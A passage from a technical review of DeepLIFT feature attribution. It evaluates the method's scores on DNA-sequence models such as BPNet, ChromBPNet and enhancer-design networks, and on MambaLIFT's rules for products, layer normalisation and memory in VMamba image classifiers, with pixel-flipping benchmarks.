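| Rescale scores with both present | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Drop in output when one is mutated | 0 | 1 |
| Rescale score of the remaining motif after the mutation | 1 | 0 |

Rescale can give the same scores to a network in which motifs are redundant and one in which they cooperate, so a single DeepLIFT map can't distinguish the two cases. Mutating a motif distinguishes them, as does computing a second DeepLIFT map after the mutation.

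### Scores against known binding sites

Movva and colleagues computed DeepLIFT scores for 4 million DNA letters from held-out chromosomes, using dinucleotide-shuffled references. They compared the scores with binding sites predicted by CENTIPEDE, a statistical program that uses other experimental data. They sorted the letters by score and divided them into 1,910 groups. In the highest-scoring group, more than 30 per cent of the letters lay in a predicted site. Across groups with scores above 0.2, the overlap correlated almost perfectly with the score (r = 0.99). Below −0.2, the overlap rose as the scores became more negative (r = −0.94).

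These correlations overstate the relationship for individual letters, because each group averages over about 2,100 letters and averaging removes the scatter. Judging by the figure for the top group, up to 70 per cent of its letters could also lie outside any predicted site. Either CENTIPEDE missed some sites or the network responds to something else, and the overlap isn't enough to tell which.

The researchers who ran the reporter assay had estimated each letter's effect from the overlapping fragments. Movva and colleagues also compared the DeepLIFT scores with these estimates at about 328,000 matches to known motifs. The correlation was 0.43 for individual matches and 0.86 after averaging over all the matches of each motif. Of the 51,730 matches that stood out by at least one method, 10,556 stood out by both, four times as many as expected by chance. Since both sets of scores come from the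 same assay, measurement errors could account for some of this agreement.

The resolution of the scores is more impressive. When the scores are averaged over about 4,000 matches to the motif of the ETS proteins, DeepLIFT highlights the six-letter core CCGGAA and almost nothing around it, whereas the assay's estimates stay raised across the surrounding 200 letters. The scores also differ between the cell lines in ways that make biological sense. The motif of HNF4, a protein important in liver development, scores highly only in HepG2 cells, and the motifs of the blood-cell proteins GATA1 and RUNX1 score highly only in K562 cells.

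The highest-scoring motif in both cell lines, TCTCGCGAGA, has no well-characterised binding protein, so comparing it with known motifs can't show whether it is a discovery or an artefact. Inserting it into random sequences and recording the change in output would at least show whether the network uses it.

### From scores to motifs with TF-MoDISco

A network trained on thousands of sequences produces thousands of score maps, too many to read one by one. TF-MoDISco (Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores) condenses them into a list of motifs. It is now usually used with DeepLIFT for BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts a protein's binding signal at each letter of a DNA sequence.

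1. Score every letter in a large set of sequences with DeepLIFT.
2. Cut out the short stretches with unusually high scores, known as seqlets.
3. Align the seqlets, cluster similar ones, and merge duplicate clusters.
4. Average each cluster into two matrices, one of letter frequencies and one of mean contribution scores.
5. Compare the resulting motifs with a database, and scan the sequences for further instances.

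In *Promoter sequence and architecture determine expression variability*, TF-MoDISco found 18,035 seqlets in promoters with steady expression and merged them into 41 groups. In promoters with variable expression, it found 21,942 seqlets and merged them into 47 groups.

*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* applies BPNet to five proteins and counts a stretch of DNA as a motif instance only if it resembles the motif's matrix of contribution scores and its total contribution is large enough. This excludes stretches that have the right letters but contribute little to the prediction, which an ordinary motif search would include because it matches only the letters.

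TF-MoDISco can also take hypothetical scores, which estimate what each letter would contribute if it stood at a given position. With reference letter $r$ and multiplier $m_b$ for letter $b$, the hypothetical score is

$$H_b = m_b - m_r.$$

The score for the letter actually present in the sequence is the ordinary DeepLIFT score, summed over the four channels. Scores for the other letters are only estimates, because the multipliers come from the unaltered sequence and changing the letter could switch some units on or off. *Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF* uses both kinds of score to infer which letters particular parts of the protein CTCF prefer. It reports using the Rescale rule and a reference consisting entirely of N, the symbol for an unknown letter.

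The workflow itself makes agreement with known biology more likely. In the Hippo study, the researchers picked the motifs by hand, partly because they resembled known ones, so finding known motifs in the final list is not independent evidence that the scores are accurate.

*JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a standard collection of binding motifs, includes motifs for 240 human proteins obtained by training BPNet models and applying DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. The curators required support from test-tube binding experiments, and these motifs have their own identifiers. Even so, checking DeepLIFT motifs against JASPAR is partly circular unless these motifs are left out.

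### How ChromBPNet's scores exposed an enzyme

*ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) adapts BPNet to predict chromatin accessibility, which is how open a stretch of DNA is to proteins. Experiments measure accessibility with an enzyme that cuts or tags open DNA. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, and DNase-seq uses DNase I. The network takes 2,114 letters of sequence and predicts the total number of cuts in the central 1,000 positions (the count) and how they are distributed (the profile).

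They first trained a version without a correction for the Tn5 enzyme on ATAC-seq data from K562 cells, then computed DeepLIFT scores separately for its count and profile outputs. The count scores highlighted familiar motifs, such as those of CTCF and SP1. The profile scores were weaker at several known motifs and highlighted many letters that matched no known motif. TF-MoDISco, run on 30,000 sequences, showed that these letters resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers to cut.

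The profile scores agreed poorly with known regulatory motifs, but they explained the network well, because it had learned the enzyme's preferences and was using them to predict where the cuts would fall. A method that returned only regulatory motifs would have hidden this problem.

Pampari and colleagues confirmed this by inserting the enzyme's preferred sequences into many randomised backgrounds and averaging the predicted profiles. The average prediction changed around the inserted letters, which is direct evidence of the network's behaviour, independent of DeepLIFT. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TSPTFBS 2.0*, use a similar test on models for 389 plant proteins. They insert each motif at five positions in 1,000 sequences that the protein doesn't bind and measure the average change in predicted binding.

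ChromBPNet trains in two stages to remove the enzyme's influence. A small network first learns the enzyme's sequence preferences from closed regions of the genome, where few regulatory proteins bind. Its weights then stay fixed while a larger network learns the rest of the signal. To check that the small network has learned only the enzyme's preferences, Pampari and colleagues run DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on it. If they find motifs of regulatory proteins, they remove more of the active regions from its training data and retrain it.

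After the correction, the Tn5 motifs disappeared from the profile scores, and inserting them no longer changed the predictions. In GM12878 cells, which don't produce GATA proteins, the uncorrected model still predicted a footprint at GATA1 motifs, but the corrected model didn't. The correction also made the profile scores of models trained separately on ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data from K562 cells more similar, reducing the Jensen–Shannon distance between them from 0.15 to 0.10 (identical distributions have a distance of 0).

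Pampari and colleagues tested ChromBPNet more broadly at matches to the CTCF motif in HepG2 cells. Its count scores had a correlation above 0.89 with those from BPNet models trained on measurements of CTCF binding. Scores from TOBIAS, an established method that looks for footprints in the cutting data, had a correlation of 0.2 with the same BPNet scores. This supports ChromBPNet's ability to locate occupied CTCF sites from accessibility alone. It is weaker support for DeepLIFT, because the ChromBPNet and BPNet scores come from similar networks and the same kind of attribution, so they could share that method's errors.

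### What the variant experiments tested

Measured effects of genetic variants are a more independent standard, but researchers have mostly used them to test the networks' predictions rather than the DeepLIFT scores.

Movva and colleagues tested MPRA-DragoNN on 40 variants that had significant effects in a different reporter assay, and it predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 32. They used mutagenesis, running the network on both versions of each sequence, because they wanted the effect of one specific change. The result is therefore evidence for the network and for mutagenesis, but it does not show how well DeepLIFT scores would have done.

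They then used the methods together on a variant near *FADS2*, a gene involved in fat metabolism. Mutagenesis gave a predicted rise in activity of 0.92 standard deviations. The DeepLIFT map suggested that activity rises because the new letter completes a motif for the protein ELK1.

Pampari and colleagues divide the work in the same way. They run ChromBPNet on both versions of a sequence and compare the predicted counts and profiles. For about 500 variants known to affect accessibility in human blood-derived cell lines, predicted and measured effect sizes had a correlation of 0.76. Enformer's published scores had a correlation of only 0.56, though Enformer has 250 million parameters and ChromBPNet has 6 million. Those scores added up predicted accessibility over about 100,000 letters, which diluted the effect of a local change. When Pampari and colleagues recomputed them over 2,000 letters,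 the correlation rose to 0.73, so the choice of output can distort a mutagenesis score as badly as a DeepLIFT score.

For one of these variants, they also computed DeepLIFT scores before and after the change. The variant breaks a motif for the protein AP1, and the score of a neighbouring AP1 motif also falls. This suggests that the two motifs cooperate. If they were redundant, the neighbour's score would rise, as the surviving motif's score does in the small networks above, from 0.5 to 1.

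ChromBPNet predicted that a new mutation in a patient with a severe, undiagnosed neurodevelopmental disorder would lower accessibility by 40 per cent in certain neurons of the fetal brain. The contribution scores attributed the drop to a newly created binding site for the repressor NR2F1. In mouse embryos, the mutated sequence lost its activity in the forebrain, hindbrain and eyes, while a nearby mutation predicted to be harmless had no effect. This confirmed that the mutation affects the sequence's activity, but confirming that NR2F1 is the reason would require an experiment on the protein or on the new site.

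Pampari and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers edited motifs in human cells or tested them in mice, and report that the results support ChromBPNet's motif instances and predicted effects. These experiments come closest to testing the scores themselves, because they disrupt the stretches of DNA that the scores highlight.

### Designing enhancers

An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on in particular cells. A network that has learned what makes enhancers work should help researchers build new ones. Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023) did this for the fruit fly brain in *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*. They used in silico mutagenesis to choose changes to the DNA sequence, and DeepExplainer, the DeepLIFT implementation in the SHAP library, to interpret them.

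The researchers started from 6,000 random sequences of 500 letters. At each step they scored all 1,500 possible single-letter changes to a sequence and kept the one that most increased the prediction for Kenyon cells, a type of neuron involved in learning. After 15 steps, most predictions had risen from near 0 to near 1. They then tested some of the resulting sequences in live flies.

| Starting sequence | Intended cells | Letters changed | Active there |
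|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Kenyon cells | 10 or 15 | 10 of 13 |
| Random | Perineurial glia | 15 | 4 of 6 |
| Genomic, predicted active but closed in Kenyon cells | Kenyon cells | 6 | 3 of 4 |

The genomic sequence that failed became active after five more changes. The three Kenyon-cell failures may not all be due to prediction errors by the network either, because those flies also lacked a Kenyon-cell marker and may have lost the cells themselves.

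The DeepExplainer maps offered an explanation of how the designs worked. Random sequences contain short repressor binding sites by chance, and the first changes tend to destroy these sites. Later changes create sites for the activators Eyeless, Mef2 and Onecut.

Taskiran and colleagues tested the part of the motif-level account that concerns repressors. They added repressor sites between the activator sites of six working enhancers, without changing the activator sites, and all six enhancers stopped working. DeepExplainer had shown where the activator sites were, but it couldn't show where a new repressor site would fit, because a contribution map scores only the letters that are present. To find those positions, they used the mutagenesis map, which shows how each possible change would affect the prediction. The fly experiments mainly validated the model's predictions and the changes chosen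 with them. They support the DeepExplainer maps less directly, by showing that the motif-level account drawn from those maps leads to correct predictions.

They tested the account further by inserting whole binding sites for Eyeless, Mef2 and Onecut into random sequences. A 49-letter piece containing the three sites still worked as an enhancer.

Such experiments matter partly because many networks are trained on accessibility, which is not the same as activity. Bravo González-Blas, Matetovici and colleagues (2024), in *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks*, selected 10,845 regions solely because they are accessible in mouse liver cells, and tested them with a reporter assay in live mouse livers and in HepG2 cells. Of the 7,198 regions with reliable measurements, 4,285 were not active in either the livers or the HepG2 cells. An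 attribution score can therefore accurately explain an accessibility prediction and still highlight DNA letters that don't help to switch on a gene.

### Noise from inputs that are not DNA

Gradient scores for DNA have a problem that doesn't arise with images. Every training input has exactly one letter at each position, so the data don't determine the network's response to other inputs, such as those with no letter or two letters at a position. Majdandzic and colleagues identified this lack of constraint as a source of noise in gradient scores.

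A single filter shows how the noise arises. Suppose its weights for A, C, G and T at some position are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and its ReLU is active and feeds the output with weight 1. Adding 3 to all four weights and subtracting 3 from the bias changes the weights to 4, 3, 3 and 3. The output stays the same for every real sequence, because each position contains exactly one letter and the added 3 cancels the subtracted 3. But gradient×input now gives an A at this position a score of 4 instead of 1, and would give a C 3 instead of 0. The training sequences cannot determine the amount added, so it is arbitrary and can differ between positions.

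This noise doesn't affect DeepLIFT if the reference is also a real sequence. The shift doesn't change the filter's activations on either the input or the reference, so the Rescale ratios stay the same. All four multipliers at the shifted position rise by the same amount, which cancels in $m_b - m_r$, so an A compared with a reference G scores 1 before and after the shift. The same cancellation occurs in integrated gradients, because the four channels add up to 1 everywhere on a straight path between two sequences.

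The protection depends on adding up the scores from all four channels, because the score for the letter present still contains the arbitrary amount on its own. It also depends on the reference's four channels adding up to 1, as they do for shuffled sequences and background frequencies. A reference of Ns, like the one in the CTCF study, is safe if the software encodes N as a quarter in each channel. If the software encodes N as four zeros, the reference is not safe unless the user first subtracts the mean from the filter's weights, as the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint recommends. For gradients, subtracting the mean over the four channels at each position has the same effect.

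A constant shift is the simplest case, but the network's response to mixtures of letters is also unconstrained, which can add noise to both the gradient and integrated gradients. Rescale avoids this noise too if the reference is a real sequence, though it still lacks implementation invariance.

### Attention layers and genotypes

Recent studies have applied DeepLIFT to architectures it wasn't designed for. *ETNet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a convolutional layer with a transformer to predict whether two enhancers touch in the folded genome. The network takes as input 2,000 letters of DNA around each enhancer, and its area under the ROC curve is between 0.875 and 0.982 in three human cell lines.

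Wang and colleagues score the letters with DeepLIFT against dinucleotide-shuffled references. They slide a window along the scores and compare each stretch with the motifs in JASPAR, accepting the best match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.8. They report that the motifs fit the cell types, which is again agreement with known biology. Interpreting the scores takes extra caution because completeness isn't guaranteed in a network with attention layers.

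Wang and colleagues' main biological claim is that important regions cooperate. In 76.7 per cent of the enhancer pairs tested, the combined effect of these regions exceeded the sum of their separate effects. DeepLIFT scores can't establish this on their own, because the score for two regions together is always the sum of their separate scores. Wang and colleagues instead shuffled regions one after another and ran the network again each time, which shows how the network combines them. Shuffling may also create new motifs by accident, so they averaged over several shuffles. They describe the motif and cooperation results as hypotheses for experiments to test.

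Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, apply DeepLIFT to their network DeepGP, which uses a person's genetic variants as input instead of DNA sequence. The input covers about 100,000 SNPs, places in the genome where people differ by a single letter. For each SNP, the network takes the number of copies of the rarer letter that the person carries, from 0 to 2. It combines these numbers with age, sex and ancestry to predict eight diseases of the heart, blood vessels and metabolism.

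Zhu and colleagues compared each SNP's DeepLIFT score with its chi-square statistic from a genome-wide association study. The statistic measures how strongly that SNP alone is associated with the disease studied. For coronary artery disease, the rank correlation was about 0.03 across all SNPs with at least nominal evidence of association, and 0.71 across those that passed the stricter threshold for genome-wide significance.

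The rise is plausible, because the ranking of weakly associated SNPs is mostly due to chance, while the strongest associations are real and useful for prediction. But the comparison isn't independent, because Zhu and colleagues ran the association study on the network's training data and used it to choose the network's input SNPs.

A perfect correlation wouldn't be the right goal either. The chi-square statistic is calculated for one SNP at a time, whereas the network takes all the SNPs as input and may not use one if a neighbouring SNP provides the same information. A low DeepLIFT score for a strongly associated SNP could reflect this redundancy or an error in the attribution, and the correlation doesn't distinguish them.

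The same ambiguity affects SNPs with high scores and weak associations, such as those near the gene *PDIA5* for type 2 diabetes. They may take part in interactions that testing one SNP at a time misses, or they may be noise. Zhu and colleagues note that DeepLIFT has no calibrated false-positive rate and that correlated inputs and the choice of reference can affect its scores, so they treat these genes as candidates for further study.

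SNPs whose rarer letter has a frequency between 1 and 5 per cent never received high scores. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the network had too few examples to learn from. The reference could also contribute. Suppose it represents a person with no copies of the rarer letter. If that letter has a frequency of 2 per cent, about 96 per cent of people match the reference and score zero, so the average over people is small even if the letter matters a great deal for those who carry it.

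One could test whether DeepGP relies on the SNPs near *PDIA5* by setting them to the reference value in people who carry the rarer letter and measuring how much the predicted risk changes. This test would require no further biological work.

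## A state-space image classifier: products, normalisation and memory

The Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with one input, but many networks also multiply one activation by another. The gates in an LSTM do this, and so do attention layers. Ancona and colleagues use a small function to show that DeepLIFT can then lose completeness:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

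Take the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0). The outputs of both ReLUs rise from 0 to 2, so $f$ rises from 0 to 4. The Rescale multipliers are ⅔ for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. If the product keeps its ordinary gradient, each factor's multiplier is the value of the other factor, which is 2. The scores are then

$$x_1: 3 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot 2 = 4, \qquad x_2: 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 4,$$

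and they add up to 8, twice the change in output.

The problem also appeared in a 64-unit LSTM that Ancona and colleagues trained to classify film reviews. The LSTM reached 87.3 per cent accuracy, the same as the shallow network on which all their methods agreed, but DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and failed to produce meaningful scores. They advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on networks with multiplicative units. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 preprint included a rule for products of two units, but the version that Ancona and colleagues tested had none, so the failure isn't evidence against DeepLIFT with a product rule.

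### Dividing a product between its factors

When the factors of $y = ab$ change from $a^0$ and $b^0$ to $a$ and $b$, the product changes by

$$\Delta y = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b.$$

The first two terms each belong to one factor. The last is an interaction, which is nonzero only if both factors change. Using the ordinary gradient at the actual input attributes $b\,\Delta a$ to one factor and $a\,\Delta b$ to the other, which counts the interaction twice. In the example above, the interaction is the entire output, so the total doubles.

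Gradient×input has the same fault. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives the doubling for the multiplicative gates of Mamba, a type of sequence model. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves it for products of piecewise-linear branches in general, counting contributions from the biases as well as the inputs.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, divide the interaction equally:

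$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac12 \Delta a\, \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac12 \Delta a\, \Delta b.$$

Each factor's multiplier is therefore the average of the other factor's two values, so $m_a = b^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta b$. In the example, both multipliers are 1 instead of 2, so the scores become 2 and 2 and completeness holds again.

For a single product, this is the two-player Shapley value. It is also the integrated gradient, because the average of $b$ along a straight path is halfway between its endpoints. The rule therefore applies integrated gradients to one product at a time, as Rescale does to single-input nonlinearities. As before, the agreement doesn't extend to whole networks. For the full function, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 2.67 and 1.33, while the Shapley values are both 2.

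A program can multiply three factors in different orders, and the order can change their attributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), with output 24. Dividing the relevance equally at each multiplication gives 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. The two-factor rule gives the same numbers with an all-zeros reference. Implementation invariance therefore fails here too, even without a ReLU.

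Kakati and Puhan avoid the choice by treating the three factors as one operation. Each factor gets its own first-order term, half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, and a third of the three-way interaction:

$$R_a = b^0 c^0 \Delta a + \tfrac12 c^0 \Delta a\, \Delta b + \tfrac12 b^0 \Delta a\, \Delta c + \tfrac13 \Delta a\, \Delta b\, \Delta c.$$

With an all-zeros reference, You and colleagues' example then gives 8, 8 and 8, the mean over the three possible groupings.

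### The selective scan

Kakati and Puhan developed these rules for VMamba, an image classifier built on state-space models. A state-space model reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running memory, called the state. At step $t$ the state $h_t$ and the output $y_t$ are

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \tau_t B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the incoming feature. The factor $\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $\tau_t B_t$ sets how strongly the new feature enters, and $C_t$ sets how the state is read out. The fixed weight $D$ lets the feature bypass the state. Mamba and VMamba compute $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, which allows them to keep some features and ignore others. This mechanism, called selection, also makes nearly every term in the two equations a product of quantities that change with the input.

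An image has no natural reading order, so VMamba scans the feature map in four directions along its rows and columns and merges the results.

MambaLIFT uses the Linear rule for dense layers and Rescale for each single-input nonlinearity, including the exponential in $\bar A_t = \exp(\tau_t A)$, where $A$ is fixed. It uses the two-factor rule for $\bar A_t h_{t-1}$ and $C_t h_t$, and the three-factor rule for $\tau_t B_t u_t$. When a quantity feeds several operations, as $\tau_t$ and $u_t$ do, MambaLIFT adds the multipliers from those operations before propagating further back. Every local rule is complete, so the pixel scores add up to the change in the class logit.

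MambaLRP, the closest competing method, is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that treats $\bar A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants on the backward pass, so all the relevance goes to the features and none to the selection. At gates it halves the relevance, as the two-factor rule does when both reference values are zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested these choices on Vim-S, another Mamba-based image classifier, with a pixel-flipping score for which higher is better. The full method scored 4.72, compared with 4.02 without the gate rule and 0.14 when the selection parameters were not treated as constants. Ordinary gradients through the selection parameters therefore made the explanations much worse, but the experiment doesn't show that selection should receive no relevance.

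### Passing scores back through memory

A feature that enters the state at one step can affect the output many steps later, so its score depends on how the backward pass treats each $\bar A_t$ in between. Suppose the old state is 1 on the reference and 3 on the input, while $\bar A_t$ is 0.5 on the reference and 0.9 on the input. The part of the state carried forward rises from 0.5 to 2.7. There are several complete ways to divide this rise of 2.2 between the old state and $\bar A_t$.

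| Value of $\bar A_t$ used as the state's multiplier | Score of the old state | Score of $\bar A_t$ | State multiplier after ten such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| Midpoint, 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.028 |
| Actual, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.349 |

MambaLIFT uses the midpoint, which is the two-factor rule. The choice matters more here than at an isolated product, as the last column shows, because the multipliers compound from step to step. A modest difference at one step can therefore determine whether a distant feature gets any credit.

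Kakati and Puhan tried all three in VMamba-T, the smaller of their two networks. The maps made with the actual values had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the midpoint maps, but the correlation fell to 0.54 with the reference values. The choice of rule therefore matters, but Kakati and Puhan didn't report a faithfulness score for the alternatives, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the midpoint is the best choice.

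They also truncated the memory, so that a feature got credit only for outputs within a fixed number of steps. The rank correlation with the full maps was 0.78 with no later steps, 0.93 with 16 and 0.998 with 256. Some of the attribution therefore comes from outputs many steps later, although outputs within a few dozen steps determine most of the ranking.

### Layer normalisation

VMamba and most transformers use layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a set of features and divides by their standard deviation:

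$$\hat x_i = r\, \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i = x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}, \qquad v = \mathrm{mean}(\xi^2).$$

LayerNorm then applies a learned scale and shift, and the shift cancels in differences. Gradient×input does badly here. Mehri and colleagues prove that its scores across a LayerNorm sum to almost zero, because multiplying all the features by the same number barely changes the output.

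Kakati and Puhan split the operation into steps that already have rules. They apply the two-factor rule to the product $r\,\xi_i$, and Rescale to the step from $v$ to $r$ because it has one input. The change in $v$ is an exact sum over the $d$ features, $\Delta v = \tfrac1d \sum_i (\xi_i^0 + \xi_i)\,\Delta\xi_i$. Subtracting the mean is linear.

Suppose two features go from (2, 0) on the reference to (4, 0), ignoring $\epsilon$. The centred values go from (1, −1) to (2, −2) and $r$ goes from 1 to ½, so the normalised values stay at (1, −1). For the first normalised value, the two-factor rule gives 0.75 to the rise in $\xi_1$ and −0.75 to the fall in $r$. The fall in $r$ comes from the same features, and once its −0.75 is passed back through $v$ and the centring, both features score 0, which is correct because the output didn't change.

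Layer-wise relevance propagation usually uses a simpler fix. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes treating $r$ as a constant, which makes LayerNorm linear, and MambaLRP treats its normalisation layers the same way. This works for methods that distribute the output value itself, but it can't be combined directly with a reference, because $r$ differs between the two runs. In the example, holding $r$ at ½ would give the first feature a score of 0.5 for an output that didn't change.

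### A convolution rule from layer-wise relevance propagation

MambaLIFT replaces DeepLIFT's Linear rule with a version of LRP's $\gamma$-rule in convolutional layers. Suppose two inputs change a convolutional unit's activation by +5 and −3, for a total change of +2. The Linear rule scores them 5 and −3. The $\gamma$-rule multiplies the contributions that have the same sign as the total change by $1 + \gamma$, then rescales all the contributions to restore the total. With $\gamma = 0.15$, the contributions become 5.75 and −3, and rescaling them to a total of 2 gives 4.18 and −2.18.

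The rule thus shrinks large contributions that nearly cancel. Such pairs probably cause much of the fine-grained noise in heatmaps of deep networks, so shrinking them should help. But in the limit of large $\gamma$, the rule keeps only contributions with the same sign as the total change, which resembles the positive-only rule that lost class information in Sixt and colleagues' experiments. With $\gamma = 0.15$ the rule keeps the opposing contributions too, but testing only explanations of the predicted class can't show how much class information the rule removes.

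Completeness is also no proof that the code is right. Kakati and Puhan checked it at 138 points inside VMamba-T and found relative errors no larger than $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$. They then planted four bugs in the code on purpose. One of them, a wrong derivative for the SiLU nonlinearity when its input hasn't changed, left every total intact. They caught it with another test, which moves the reference very close to the input and checks that the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient. (This test works only with $\gamma = 0$, because the $\gamma$-rule doesn't reduce to the gradient.)

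### Pixel flipping on held-out images

Kakati and Puhan tested faithfulness on two released classifiers, VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B, using 2,000 ImageNet validation images. They used half of the images to choose $\gamma$ and the reference on VMamba-T, and kept the other half for the final comparison. They chose $\gamma = 0.15$ and averaged the scores over four random-noise references.

The test replaces pixels with the mean colour, a tenth of the image at a time, and records the logit of the predicted class. It runs once from the highest-ranked pixel down and once from the lowest-ranked pixel up. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves, so a method scores well if its highest-ranked pixels matter a lot and its lowest-ranked pixels matter little. The results on the 1,000 held-out images were as follows.

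| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, same noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The lead over MambaLRP is 0.28 on the smaller network, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.35. On the larger network it is 0.09, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.16. Both differences are statistically significant, but the one on the larger network is small.

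Replacing pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image nearly removed MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP. The interval for the difference was 0.00 to 0.12 on VMamba-T and −0.03 to 0.09 on VMamba-B. By criteria fixed in advance, with a margin of 0.10, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and equivalent to it on VMamba-B. Its lead over integrated gradients with the same references was much more robust, at about 1.0 or more under both kinds of replacement.

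As in Prakash and colleagues' DNA benchmark, the ranking uses the absolute size of each score, so a method could get many signs wrong without getting a worse result. Kakati and Puhan also had to adapt MambaLRP to VMamba, since the original study used Vim-S, but they tuned its $\gamma$ on the same images they used to tune their own method.

### What produced the gain

MambaLIFT differs from integrated gradients and MambaLRP in several ways at once. The scores on the 1,000 tuning images help to separate them.

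| | Mean-colour reference | Blurred reference | Four noise references | MambaLRP (no reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 1.89 |
| $\gamma = 0.15$ | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 3.79 |
| $\gamma = 0.25$ | 3.82 | 3.71 | 4.07 | 3.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 2.11 | 2.52 | |

Most of MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients comes from the $\gamma$-rule for convolutions. With noise references, MambaLIFT scores 4.10 with the $\gamma$-rule and 2.79 without it, while integrated gradients scores 2.52. DeepLIFT's Linear rule, Rescale and the new rules for products, normalisation and memory therefore beat integrated gradients by only 0.27 in this setting. MambaLRP gains more from its $\gamma$-rule, rising from 1.89 to 3.85.

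MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP comes from the noise references. With the mean-colour reference, MambaLIFT's best score at any $\gamma$ tested was 3.83, slightly below MambaLRP's 3.85. Averaging over several noisy references may help partly by smoothing out random variation in the maps. A comparison with MambaLRP averaged over several noisy copies of the input would have been more informative, since MambaLRP was run without averaging.

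The mean-colour reference did worst without the $\gamma$-rule, even though the test replaces pixels with exactly that colour. A pixel that already has the mean colour scores zero, as black pixels did with a black reference, and replacing it changes nothing. But the scores also have to predict what happens when thousands of other pixels change at the same time. On this network, the local rules help most with the mean-colour reference, which suits integrated gradients least. With this reference, integrated gradients hardly beats a random order, while the full set of rules still reaches 2.05.

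### A different reference gives a different map

Kakati and Puhan measured how much the maps depend on the reference, using $\gamma = 0$ so that the convolution rule wouldn't affect the comparison. For each of the 1,000 tuning images, they computed maps with several references and compared each with the map from the mean-colour reference.

| Reference | Mean change in logit | Rank correlation with the mean-colour map |
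|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Slight blur (5 pixels) | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Strong blur (20 pixels) | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Four noise images, averaged | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The class logit is almost equally low for the black, white, mean-colour and noise references, so the change in logit to be attributed is practically the same for each. By the usual advice to choose a reference with a neutral output, the four are therefore about equally good. Their attribution maps nevertheless have little in common, even though all of them satisfy completeness exactly.

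Unlike the other references, the slightly blurred one still contains much of the object. Its average change in logit is only 5.28, and the scores measure what the fine detail adds. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on texture might therefore choose it.

Part of the disagreement with black and white references is unavoidable, because pixels that match their reference always score zero. A correlation of 0.11 is still too low to present one heatmap from one reference as the explanation of an image. Noise references produced the maps with the best pixel-flipping scores, which is a reason to prefer them for finding influential pixels. Based on the scores above, this preference depends only to a limited extent on the convolution rule.

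### Do the scores of mechanisms predict interventions?

Because MambaLIFT keeps the contributions of computations separate until they merge, it can also give a score for each mechanism in each of VMamba-T's 14 blocks. The features that enter the state had positive total scores in all 14 blocks, while selection ($\tau$, $B$ and $C$ together) had negative ones in nine. An engineer might read this as evidence that selection works against the predicted class in those nine blocks.

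To test such readings, Kakati and Puhan reset only one mechanism in one block to its reference value and recorded the drop in the logit. If the mechanism scores predicted these drops, higher scores should go with larger drops.

| Mechanism | Rank correlation of score and drop, noise references |
|---|---|
| Features entering the state | 0.29 |
| Whole scan branch | 0.24 |
| Features skipping the state | 0.06 |
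| Selection | −0.09 |
| Memory | −0.11 |

Across the whole network, on 250 images, MambaLIFT attributed 30 per cent of the change in logit to memory, meaning information carried from one scan step to a later one. Preventing changes in this information from carrying over should then lower the logit, but it raised the logit by 29 per cent of the change being explained. With the blurred reference, MambaLIFT attributed 56 per cent to memory, and the intervention lowered the logit by 15 per cent.

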